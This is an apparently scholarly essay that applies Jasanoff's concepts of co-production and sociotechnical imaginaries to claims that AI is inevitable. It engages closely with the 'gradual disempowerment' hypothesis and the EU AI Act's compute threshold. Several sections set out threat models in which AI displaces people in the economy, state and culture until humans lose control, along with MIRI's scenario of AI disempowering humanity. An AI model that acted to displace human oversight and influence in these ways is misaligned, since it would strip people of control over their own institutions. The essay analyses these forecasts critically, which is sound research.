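# Co-production, sociotechnical imaginaries and the claim that AI is inevitable

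## Gradual disempowerment and technological determinism

Governments, technology companies and critics of those companies often describe advanced artificial intelligence as inevitable. Some say the same of its consequences, including a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape each other, have long distrusted such claims. They point out that people decide which technologies to fund, build, buy and regulate, and could have decided differently.

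Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University argues in her thesis of co-production that ways of knowing the world and ways of ordering society take shape together. With Sang-Hyun Kim, she has studied how shared visions of the future influence which technologies a country pursues. On her view, a forecast in which machines advance and people merely adapt would leave out much of what determines the result.

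Whether that objection succeeds depends on what is being forecast. One forecast, gradual disempowerment, has drawn wide attention in AI safety research. It is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover.

### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could lose control to AI gradually, without any system seizing it. Much earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had imagined an abrupt event, in which a powerful system takes control before people can respond. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, they say, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People keep these systems roughly on course through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also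 because the systems need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep most of them cooperative, and a firm that depends on workers has to pay them. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to function.

AI could end that dependence. In the economy, once AI systems can do the same work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep their human staff will tend to lose business to firms that have replaced theirs. As wages become a smaller share of total income, human customers account for a smaller share of spending, and producers have less reason to make what people want. Managers face the same pressure as their employees, because if AI makes better commercial decisions, companies whose executives insist on deciding for themselves fall behind.

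A similar argument applies to the state. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI profits has little financial reason to heed citizens who pay hardly any tax. If AI systems also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, rulers no longer have to worry that these people will refuse orders. Elections might continue, but voters would have much less practical leverage over the government.

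Culture is the less obvious case. So far, people have produced and passed on nearly all cultural material, so its survival has depended loosely on their welfare. If AI systems come to produce most of this material and choose what each person sees, that dependence weakens further, and content can spread because it exploits human weaknesses.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. For example, companies can use economic power to gain political influence, then use that influence to obtain rules that favour further automation. AI systems may also follow bad incentives more efficiently than people, who sometimes refuse to do something harmful even when the market rewards it. Eventually, in this scenario, people can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes, and perhaps cannot secure their own subsistence. This could happen even if every AI system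 did what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not by itself prevent it.

All this is an argument about incentives. The same researchers published a peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where position papers argue for a view rather than report experiments. No society has gone through the whole process, so nobody has measured it.

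### Whether its proponents think it avoidable

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but also that it is "currently possible to intervene". They suggest measuring how much influence people retain in each domain, restricting what AI systems may decide or own, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and strengthening the institutions through which people act. These proposals depend on international coordination, because a country that accepts such limits alone may lose ground to one that refuses them.

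Two of the six co-authors have since rejected inevitability more explicitly. According to *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, an account of David Duvenaud's views from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, the outcome "isn't inevitable" and calls for collective action now. David Krueger later founded Evitable, a nonprofit whose core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice".

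Some popular accounts state the claim more strongly than the original paper does. The summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Duvenaud describes the thesis as holding that AI capable of all human work "inevitably leads to" disempowerment. The paper's abstract states only that incremental improvements in AI "can undermine" human influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) credits gradual scenarios with taking social institutions seriously but finds that they keep "a largely technologically deterministic structure". Whether that criticism is fair depends on what "determinism" means, and scholars have used the word in several senses.

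### Technological determinism and autonomous technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum takes priority. Very few scholars defend the strong form, which survives mostly in how people talk and reason. Sally Wyatt's *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) sorts these ways of talking and reasoning into four kinds.

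People use justificatory determinism to defend decisions, as when an employer tells staff that AI leaves no alternative to redundancies. Descriptive determinism is the kind that scholars document in other people's thinking without adopting it themselves. Methodological determinism means starting from the technologies available to a society and working outward to their social effects. Normative determinism concerns technology that has grown so large and complex that it escapes political accountability, so that standards such as efficiency replace public judgement about what the technology is for.

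The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is methodologically determinist in the terms of this list. It starts from what AI systems will be able to do and traces the effects on wages, taxes and votes. Jedlička's own definition of determinism covers this approach, since it includes any way of constructing scenarios "that privileges technical momentum". The hypothesis also describes something close to normative determinism, but as a danger to prevent. Its use would be justificatory only if someone cited it as a reason to stop resisting.

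The fear of technology beyond political control is much older than AI. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase for all ideas "to the effect that technology is somehow out of control by human agency". He took the notion mainly from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that technique had come to obey laws of its own. But Winner called the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and wanted to know why so many serious people had arrived at it. He also admitted that it could do harm. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner quoted "Men may be captives, but only of other men", the economist Seymour Melman's reply to talk of people in the grip of their weapons.

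Winner kept the idea anyway, because he thought it exposed questions that ordinary political analysis overlooks. Besides asking who governs, he asked "What governs?", meaning which technical requirements constrain a society regardless of who holds office. One of his answers was reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have. A ministry that redesigns its services around what an AI system can process would be a small present-day example. On this account, people can freely build arrangements that later leave them with few practical choices, even if machines have no will of their own.

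### Why STS rejected determinism

The case against determinism is partly historical. Historians and sociologists who study how particular technologies developed find that engineers, companies and officials wanted different things, and that the result depended on who prevailed. For example, most household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than burning gas. MIT Technology Review's column *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes this to the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier, not to technical necessity. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to an open door. People open it by inventing something, and people then decide whether to walk through it.

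Another objection to determinism is political. Wyatt wrote that it "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use" and leaves workers and citizens with few options. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a critique of information retrieval research, finds this effect in computing today, where researchers who take an AI-shaped future as given restrict themselves to moderating or delaying its harms. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that STS has "conclusively rejected" determinism.

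Rejecting determinism leaves open whether a society could have avoided a technology altogether. The refrigerator example shows that one design could have beaten another, but not that industrial societies could have done without mechanical refrigeration. Similarly, evidence that countries use AI in different ways will not show that they could have done without it. Lawson, a theorist of technology, argues that scholars' agreement that determinism is false obscures a problem in how they treat technology. Winner himself grew impatient with his colleagues. G. Pascal Zachary (2026), in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, quotes an essay from about 25 years ago in which Winner granted that the new theories were useful for reconstructing past choices but found them "distinctly impotent" on matters still undecided. Dotson (2015) notes that determinism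 persists partly because everyday experience seems to confirm it, since people keep having to adapt to devices they never asked for. Scholars therefore cannot attribute its popularity to ignorance of their case studies.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Much of this disagreement comes from a single word. In arguments about AI, "inevitable" has at least four meanings.

- **It will happen whatever anyone does.** The scholar Krook, in a 2025 scenario that Jedlička reviews, expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy that nobody challenges.
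- **Someone will build it once the means exist.** Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), a reposted Guardian column, treats as a Silicon Valley mantra.
- **No single actor can stop it.** If one AI company stopped training more capable models, its competitors would carry on and take its customers.
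- **It will happen unless actors coordinate.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, depicts human disempowerment or extinction as virtually certain without radical, coordinated international action, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025).

The claim that something will happen whatever anyone does is stronger than the claim that no single actor can stop it. The first covers every combination of choices, including one in which all governments and companies stop at once, while the second covers only cases where one party changes course and the rest continue. For example, one fishing boat cannot save the stock by staying in harbour, because the others will catch the fish it leaves, but a quota that binds the whole fleet may save it. It therefore does not follow from "no company can stop this alone" that companies and governments cannot stop it together.

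Altman, by contrast, was making a claim about invention. Even if he were right, disempowerment would not follow, because it depends on how widely firms and governments deploy AI and what authority they give it. Nuclear power and human cloning show that having a technology does little to determine how widely it is used.

People can also switch between meanings without noticing. *The Stories We Govern By* observes that the investor Marc Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory while assuming that free markets and technical progress reliably lead to human flourishing.

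The gradual disempowerment hypothesis fits the claims about single actors and coordination much better than it fits fatalism. Competition drives the process, since each firm that automates and each state that relies on AI revenue does so partly because holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for international coordination, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Their statement about intervention includes the word "currently", and they describe the eventual loss of influence as effectively irreversible, so the hypothesis is conditional now but predicts a later time when it would no longer be. "Inevitable" would then mean something different to people who had lost the means to act than it does to people who still have them.

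This answers part of Jedlička's charge, because a conditional forecast is not deterministic in the strong sense. But it still needs a reason to expect that people will fail to meet the condition, and here his criticism has force. He observes that feedback in the gradual scenarios only increases risk, and that society is passive in them, with little room for unions, protest movements or political conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. That reply concerns a late stage and barely addresses the years in which human cooperation still matters to employers and governments. Organised resistance has already had some success. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won contractual limits on the use of AI.

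The strike can support either side. It shows people changing the terms on which an industry adopts AI, as Jedlička would expect. But it worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI will remove that need.

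## Jasanoff's concept of co-production

Jedlička's complaint that society is passive in the gradual scenarios reflects a more general idea in STS, which Jasanoff calls co-production. The idea is that people change their technical knowledge and social arrangements together, and neither comes first. In *States of Knowledge*, an essay collection she edited, Jasanoff (2004) argued that the ways people know and represent the world "are inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it".

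The claim covers influence in both directions. Knowledge and artefacts are products of social work, because people have to pay for them, agree on methods and persuade others to trust the results. They also help constitute social life, because people organise themselves around what they know and have built.

In a national census, knowledge and social order shape each other. Officials have to decide what counts as a household or an occupation, and citizens have to be willing to answer. The results then determine how many seats a region has in parliament and where a government builds schools. Over time, people may start to describe themselves in the census's categories. The political scientist Benedict Anderson, whom Jasanoff discusses, described the census as one of the tools that gave people a shared national identity.

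### What co-production is not

Unlike technological determinists, co-productionists hold that laws and political institutions lead technical investment as often as they follow it, and that new machines enter societies that already have rich and poor, managers and workers. Jasanoff (2002), in *New Modernities*, cited the history of housework as an example. A century of domestic machinery did little to reduce the hours women spent on housework or to change who did it, contrary to what one would expect from the machines' capabilities alone.

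Co-production also differs from social determinism, the view that scientific findings merely reflect the interests of the people who make them. Jasanoff dislikes the phrase "social construction" because it suggests that society exists first and then produces the facts. Interest groups, markets and states need explaining too, and scientific knowledge is part of the explanation. Physical things also limit what people can successfully claim about them.

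Public administration uses "co-production" in an unrelated sense, to mean that citizens help to provide a public service, as when patients help to design a clinic or residents run a neighbourhood watch with the police. Jasanoff's thesis is not a recommendation to involve the public. Co-production in her sense also occurs when a few officials and engineers decide everything in private.

### Two strands of research

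Jasanoff divides earlier scholarship on co-production into constitutive and interactional strands. Constitutive research asks how something new becomes a recognised part of the world, and how people come to regard it as natural or social. Its leading figure, the French scholar Bruno Latour, argued that people make the boundary between nature and society. For example, when scientists near Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, they produced an exact genetic copy of another animal, something no farmer had ever bred. Yet people soon classed her with other livestock as a product of animal husbandry. Jasanoff doubts that a cloned human would have fitted any existing category so easily.

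Interactional research assumes that people already distinguish science from politics, and studies conflicts between the two. The standard case is Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of a dispute between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes in seventeenth-century England. Boyle used an air pump to establish facts by experiment. Hobbes objected that anyone who accepted those facts was accepting the authority of the experimenter. Because England had recently been through a civil war, the philosophical question of whose word to trust was also politically dangerous. Shapin and Schaffer concluded that people who settle how to obtain reliable knowledge are also settling a problem of social order.

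Jasanoff draws on both strands but criticizes Latour's. Latour describes networks that join people, instruments and ideas but says little about who gains or loses when a network forms, which a study of power needs to explain.

### What people make in the process

Identities, institutions, discourses and representations recur in the book's case studies. Identities are the roles through which people understand themselves and one another. For instance, French patients with muscular dystrophy and their families became partners, as well as subjects, in research on the disease. Institutions, such as courts, laboratories and government agencies, preserve accepted ways of answering questions, which officials rely on when they face something unfamiliar.

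Discourses are ways of talking about a problem that make some responses seem reasonable. For example, African governments once had to discuss the elephant as a species in danger everywhere. They gradually won acceptance for talking instead about elephant populations that people could manage locally, which allowed a single policy to include both hunting and protection.

Representations include maps, statistics, images and computer models. Scholars of science had long studied how researchers produce them. Jasanoff wanted more attention to their political uses and to the assumptions about human behaviour they contain. She later developed a separate concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, for shared visions of a desirable future.

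### How the climate became global

Clark Miller's chapter in Jasanoff's collection applies the idea to climate science. Scientists had long suspected that carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet, and Miller wanted to know why governments began to build global institutions around the problem only in the late 1980s.

Part of his answer concerns the word "climate". For most of the twentieth century, meteorologists used it to mean the average weather of a particular place. *Climate and Man*, the US Department of Agriculture's 1941 yearbook, gave over 1,100 of its roughly 1,200 pages to regional farming, crops and local weather records. In 1966 a US National Academy of Sciences report discussed carbon dioxide alongside smog, city growth and deliberate weather modification. It cited estimates of a few degrees of warming and remarked that natural climate changes had sometimes been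 catastrophic locally without halting civilisation. If that was right, the affected communities would have to cope, and a world body would have little to do.

Atmospheric modellers instead used computers to represent the air, oceans, ice and vegetation as one climate system, which emissions could disturb as a whole. The Academy was still resisting this view in a 1983 report. It warned that carbon dioxide looked "intractable" as a global problem, and preferred to treat it as many local changes in rainfall, rivers and sea level. Five years later, two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which took the climate system as its subject. The 1992 climate treaty used the same concept.

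Scientists and officials now had a single global object to worry about, and a global institution seemed the natural body to deal with it. The size of the expected warming does not explain the change. Miller compares the 1966 figures with the IPCC's later range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and they are not far apart.

That institution had no agreed form. The United States sent more than twenty people to the first meeting, in November 1988. Germany's weather office, which had no responsibility for climate policy, left the invitation until the week before the meeting, then forwarded it to a research committee, which sent one academic. The members eventually agreed that governments would approve the panel's reports and that scientists would review its work on climate science. They publicised the breadth of this process. A 1992 supplement listed 118 scientists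 who helped write the background papers, 380 reviewers from 63 countries, and delegates from 47 countries who agreed the text.

Developing countries then objected to a proposal for the IPCC to host the treaty negotiations as well. They argued that poverty, fairness and access to technology were political matters, and the UN General Assembly created a separate negotiating committee. This political dispute over the limits of the panel's work therefore did much to define its role as a scientific adviser.

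Miller's case includes all four products: a model of the climate system, a language of global risk, a new panel, and the role of the expert who advises the world's governments. Miller explains how people came to understand a physical process as a global one, and whom they then trusted to deal with it. This does not imply that scientists invented global warming.

### The European Union's computing threshold

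The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a smaller example. Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. The Act classifies models with such capabilities as having "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties to assess and reduce the dangers.

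According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the law's original framework regulated AI systems according to the context in which they were used, regardless of the underlying technology. ChatGPT appeared while the law was still being negotiated. Lawmakers then added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models and used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models needed the closest supervision.

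In Jasanoff's terms, the representation here is a measurement. Engineers already counted training operations for their own purposes, but lawmakers used the total as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. That use required a decision about what to count, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on training compute, as the total is usually called. The Commission favored compute as a measure for general-purpose models partly because it is "straightforward for providers to estimate" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

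The discourse is the language of systemic risk, which financial regulators had used for banks whose failure could cause other banks to fail. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. This flexibility is useful to officials because they can impose duties before anyone has established which models are dangerous.

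The rule also gave some companies a new identity, as providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty can arise before training begins, because developers allocate computing power well in advance. The notice must include the company's estimate and the method behind it, so its engineers now have to keep records that regulators can use.

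The institution is the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. The European Commission says that providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Office "without delay". Amendments to the Act in 2026 centralised more of the enforcement there, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The parts depend on one another. Without the measurement, the Office would have no quick way to tell which companies to supervise, and the measurement has legal force only because of the category.

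ChatGPT came before the law, as a determinist could point out, but co-production does not require technology and law to change at the same time. ChatGPT's release also did not determine the form the law took. Lawmakers could have classified models by their results on safety tests or by how many people use them. The Commission's research arm has since studied both options, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

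The Commission can amend the figure without new legislation, and Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

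In April 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July but did not suspend the duties of general-purpose model providers (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

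So advances in computing are putting pressure on the law, while governments bargain over which companies it should cover. It is less clear whether the law also affects the technology. If tens of models were about to cross the threshold, the rule had probably done little to discourage developers from training large models. The example is good evidence that officials and companies worked out together how to classify and supervise these models, but much weaker evidence that the rule influenced which models companies built.

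### Whether co-production explains causes

Someone could accept all of this and still think co-production explains very little. If science and society always shape each other, the word may only be a new label for events that historians could describe without it. The concept does not rank causes or predict what will happen next.

Jasanoff raises this worry herself, writing that a theory of society has to offer more than the children's song in which everything hangs together because it is all one piece. She asks whether her approach can avoid both single-cause explanations and a "mind-numbing holism".

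The climate case shows that the worry is reasonable. Miller criticises other scholars for explaining globalisation by long trends in trade and technology, which he says cannot explain why global institutions multiplied when they did. Yet his own account includes several possible causes of the IPCC's timing, such as better climate models and the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the UN Environment Programme wanted to use as a template. He does not single out any of them as the driving force, and he says that co-productionist accounts typically have no independent prime mover. His account does not establish whether the IPCC would have existed without the climate models.

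Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom rather than a theory, meaning a way of interpreting complicated events that includes what other approaches leave out. A full theory would have to claim "lawlike consistency and predictive power". She thought such a theory premature because the research she was drawing on had mostly uncovered local and contingent arrangements. She compares the problem to one in biology, where the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that genes, organisms and environments all act on one another, so an explanation by genes alone is bound to omit too much.

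Jasanoff makes modest claims about prediction. Co-production can reveal persistent cultural patterns, which may help people imagine how change could happen. But she wonders why any social science would claim to predict the future of societies where surprises are so common.

Jasanoff says that co-production calls for illustration "rather than proof". That is a fair description of what the case studies can support, but it makes the idea difficult to test. A researcher who looks for illustrations will usually find them, and it is hard to say what sort of event would count against the idea.

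Individual histories written in the idiom are easier to test. Jasanoff retells one from the historian William Storey, about small planters in colonial Mauritius who grew a sugar cane called Uba. In 1937 the sugar factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for it, and the planters rioted. The British government ended the dispute by supplying new hybrid canes with better yields. Storey describes a crop and a colonial order changing together, but he also describes a sequence of causes. Another historian could ask whether restoring the old price would have ended the riots just as well. The idiom allows that question, but answering it would take other evidence, such as a similar dispute in which the government changed the price but not the canes.

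Forecasts about AI raise the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues do rank causes, since they expect competition to overpower the laws, habits and protests that might restrain it. Jasanoff's work gives good reason to ask whether they have overlooked how firms, markets and governments will change as AI does. But those changes could strengthen competitive pressure as easily as weaken it. An opponent of the forecast would have to show that they will weaken it enough to matter, and that people will still have a real part in making them.

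## Jasanoff's concept of sociotechnical imaginaries

Co-production is a claim about how knowledge and social order change together, but it does not explain why a society takes one path when several are open. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary partly to answer that question. For them, an imaginary is a widely shared picture of a good future that depends on science and technology and that institutions help to sustain. According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, governments use such pictures to justify spending on research, and successful research then makes those governments look like responsible guardians of the public good.

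### From nations to firms and movements

Jasanoff and Kim first studied sociotechnical imaginaries at the level of countries. With their colleague Stefan Sperling, they planned a two-year project, starting in 2007, on the United States, South Korea and Germany. Their proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, says that imaginaries both describe futures people can reach and prescribe which ones they ought to reach.

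One of their examples was the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk, who became famous for claiming to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators found that he had fabricated results and broken ethical rules. In a poll taken after the scandal, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it had the necessary "indigenous technology". Foreign observers dismissed this as nationalism. Jasanoff and colleagues thought that Koreans understood the scandal but saw the research as part of their country's economic future, which they wanted to protect from foreign competitors.

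Jasanoff and Kim introduced the concept to other scholars in a 2009 article comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" (quoted in Carrigan 2021, *The voyages of concepts*) tied to the design and completion of "nation-specific" projects. Under this definition, a company or a protest movement could influence a nation's imaginary but could not have one of its own.

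Jasanoff removed that restriction in *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a book she and Kim edited in 2015, so that corporations, social movements and professional societies could also have imaginaries. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, gives IBM, Apple, the Gates Foundation and Greenpeace as examples. *Shaping the future* (2025), a review of research on the concept by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, reports that Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". People who hold such a vision share ideas about how to live together. They expect advances in science and technology to make that life possible, and that life to support further advances.

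The definition no longer refers to the nation, so something else has to distinguish an imaginary from any popular idea about the future. The new wording largely makes that distinction.

### The 2015 definition clause by clause

"Collectively held" excludes the private visions of individuals. An inventor's idea becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. CASTAC (2024), an anthropology blog, describes the faith many people in the Netherlands have that the country's engineers can solve any problem with water. A Dutch citizen can share this faith without having read any plans for a dyke. The definition sets no minimum number of believers. Rudek (2021) points out in *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview* that the definition also doesn't explain how a vision becomes collective.

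An imaginary is institutionally stabilised when laws, budgets, agencies or buildings keep it going after its first promoters have left. According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, Jasanoff recommends looking at court cases because judges who must choose between rival ideas of the good often reproduce the dominant one.

Public performance means that people act out the future as well as describe it. One chapter of the 2015 book concerns Rwanda, where President Paul Kagame's government hoped to use information technology to help rebuild the country after the genocide. *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, recounts the opening of a public computer centre there, at which schoolchildren sang and performed a comic sketch about how computers would transform their lives. Rudek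 asks how a researcher could measure such performances, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

The word "desirable" in Jasanoff's definition causes the most trouble when the concept is applied to talk about AI. Jasanoff emphasizes positive visions because she thinks people who develop new technologies start from a hope of social progress, even when they also have fears. The word describes what the holders of a vision want and does not imply that the scholar approves. In another chapter, William Storey traces how the colonial politician Cecil Rhodes imagined a southern Africa of mines, farms and racially segregated housing. Rhodes and his followers desired this future, though the people it confined did not.

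### How an imaginary develops

In the book's last chapter, Jasanoff distinguishes four phases: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. An imaginary usually originates with an individual, as Rhodes's vision did, or with a small elite.

People embed a vision by attaching it to things that last, such as buildings, laws and habits. Rhodes's ideas became part of the infrastructure of a racist state and outlived him by decades. Embedding can also take place in a laboratory. Trautmansdorff and Felt, whose work Hendriks and colleagues discuss, studied digital border controls in Europe and found that repeated experiments and projects had helped stabilise the vision behind them. Outside the laboratory, the same systems were messy and contested.

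Resistance can be protest or criticism, but opponents often present a future of their own. In a conflict over coal that Delina studied, one side imagined secure domestic energy and economic growth. The other wanted a fair and democratic move away from coal, with less pollution and fewer human rights violations.

Extension occurs when people carry an established imaginary to a new place, where they usually change it. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff studied three countries that adopted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation. In Britain it became a local project at Cambridge University, in Portugal a nationwide network for catching up with richer countries, and in Singapore a way for a small state to gain allies abroad.

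These phases work better as a guide for historians than as a sequence every vision must follow. Many visions never get beyond the first phase. Sippel and Visser have proposed adding a final phase, since imaginaries also lose their appeal. The landscapes and relationships that people altered to fit them sometimes remain afterward.

### How imaginaries differ from forecasts, plans, ideologies and myths

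Driverless cars illustrate how an imaginary differs from a forecast and a policy plan. "Half of new cars will drive themselves by 2040" is a forecast. It will turn out true or false, and a taxi driver can believe it while hoping it is wrong. A government programme that pays for test tracks and sets a deadline is a policy plan, and voters can hold a minister responsible for it. The imaginary is the shared picture, perhaps of a city without traffic deaths where old people can travel wherever they like, that makes the plan seem sensible. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, imaginaries are less explicit, less tied to a single issue and less politically accountable than policy agendas.

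Firms also make promises to attract investors and partners, and sociologists call these promises expectations. In Germany, for example, industry associations promoted "Industry 4.0", the digital automation of factories, by explaining to companies how it would improve their operations. Meyer distinguished these specific promises from the broader imaginary of Germany's future as an industrial nation.

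Jasanoff also separates imaginaries from ideology. An ideology is a general set of beliefs about how people should organise society, and it need not involve any particular technology. A socialist and a free-market liberal could share the picture of the driverless city but disagree about who should own the cars.

The Canadian communication scholar Vincent Mosco used "myth" for something closer to an imaginary. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004) he studied promises that computer networks would end distance, conflict and even politics as people had known them. A myth in his sense is a story that lifts people out of ordinary life, and he thought it more useful to ask whether a myth was alive than whether it was true. Mosco also argued that technologies such as electricity had their greatest effects after people found them boring and the myths around them had faded. An imaginary, by contrast, may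 be strongest when it has become boring, because by then people have built it into their institutions.

Stephen Hilgartner, an American STS scholar, introduced the idea of vanguard visions in a chapter of the collection *Science and Democracy*. A vanguard vision is a future that a small group close to a technology's development deliberately promotes before wider society has accepted it. He developed the idea by studying advocates of synthetic biology, who hoped to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. A vanguard vision can become an imaginary, but its promoters may also fail to persuade anyone else.

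### Whether disempowerment by AI can be an imaginary

On a strict reading of the 2015 definition, "AI will disempower us" cannot be an imaginary, because most people who make the prediction hope it will not come true. But Jasanoff loosens the definition later in the same chapter by adding, in parentheses, "or of resistance against the undesirable". Her colleagues at the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society also use the term loosely in *Methodological Pointers*, which credits films such as *Godzilla* with helping to define "the postwar imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe".

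The phrase about resistance gives little support for treating a prediction that people will lose influence as an imaginary, because people who resist a technology usually have some idea of the life they are defending. The 2015 book includes a chapter on Austria, where resistance to certain technologies became part of the national identity. Austrians who held that vision could picture a desirable Austria without those technologies. A bare prediction that people will lose authority over AI contains no such picture, so it is only a forecast. The idea that people will keep authority over AI, by treaty if necessary, could become an imaginary.

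*The Stories We Govern By* passes over this difference. Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared three camps in the debate over AI risk, using one text for each. They looked at the future each text portrays, its view of society, the role it gives science, and how much influence it leaves people over the outcome.

| Camp | Text | Feared future | Who can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | AI disempowers or kills humanity | Governments acting together, if they act soon |
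| Accelerationism | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
| Critical AI scholarship | *Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI deepens existing inequality | Marginalised communities, which may refuse a technology |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. Such forecasts are conditional, like the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Yet the study calls MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", although MIRI wants governments to build a global "off switch" for AI development. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking isn't being fatalistic about lung disease. Oldenburg and Papyshev also designed the study to investigate how the three groups make AI's future seem inevitable, which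 encouraged this conclusion.

They have a stronger case on who gets to act. MIRI looks mainly to governments and experts, Andreessen sees government intervention as an obstacle, and DAIR wants people harmed by technology to take part in research from the start. The camps therefore disagree about who should hold power as well as what AI will do.

Oldenburg and Papyshev quote Jasanoff's phrase "desirable futures" and then apply her concept to the catastrophe MIRI describes, without discussing the conflict. Their own analysis suggests a way around it. MIRI's text also describes a future that MIRI wants, in which humanity survives because governments have kept the ability to stop dangerous AI. That vision could meet the "desirable" part of Jasanoff's definition.

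It is harder to say whether it meets the other clauses. The accelerationist text is one investor's manifesto, and a single text cannot show that a vision is collectively held. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Concern about losing control of AI has some institutional support in Britain, where a public body, the AI Security Institute, works on that risk among others. But a government can study a danger without its citizens sharing any vision of how to live safely with it.

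Gradual disempowerment has even less support of this kind. Jasanoff complained in a Harvard Gazette podcast (2024) that people link AI with extinction but offer "very little specificity about the pathways". The following year, Kulveit and colleagues described a pathway through wages, taxes and votes. This makes their forecast easier to check, but it is still a forecast. Their proposals to limit what AI may decide and to tax its revenue suggest a future they would prefer. A small group of researchers and campaigners has promoted that future so far, which makes "vanguard vision" the closest of these terms.

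### Criticisms of the concept

Some critics think that Jasanoff's work still centers on the nation. The BSLS review observes that most chapters of the 2015 book still follow national lines and discuss other groups mainly where they encounter a national imaginary. Jasanoff's preferred method, comparison, encourages this focus. Futures Garden notes that nations are much easier to compare than social movements, which have no clear borders. A scholar who starts with countries may then find national differences partly because those were the differences the study could detect.

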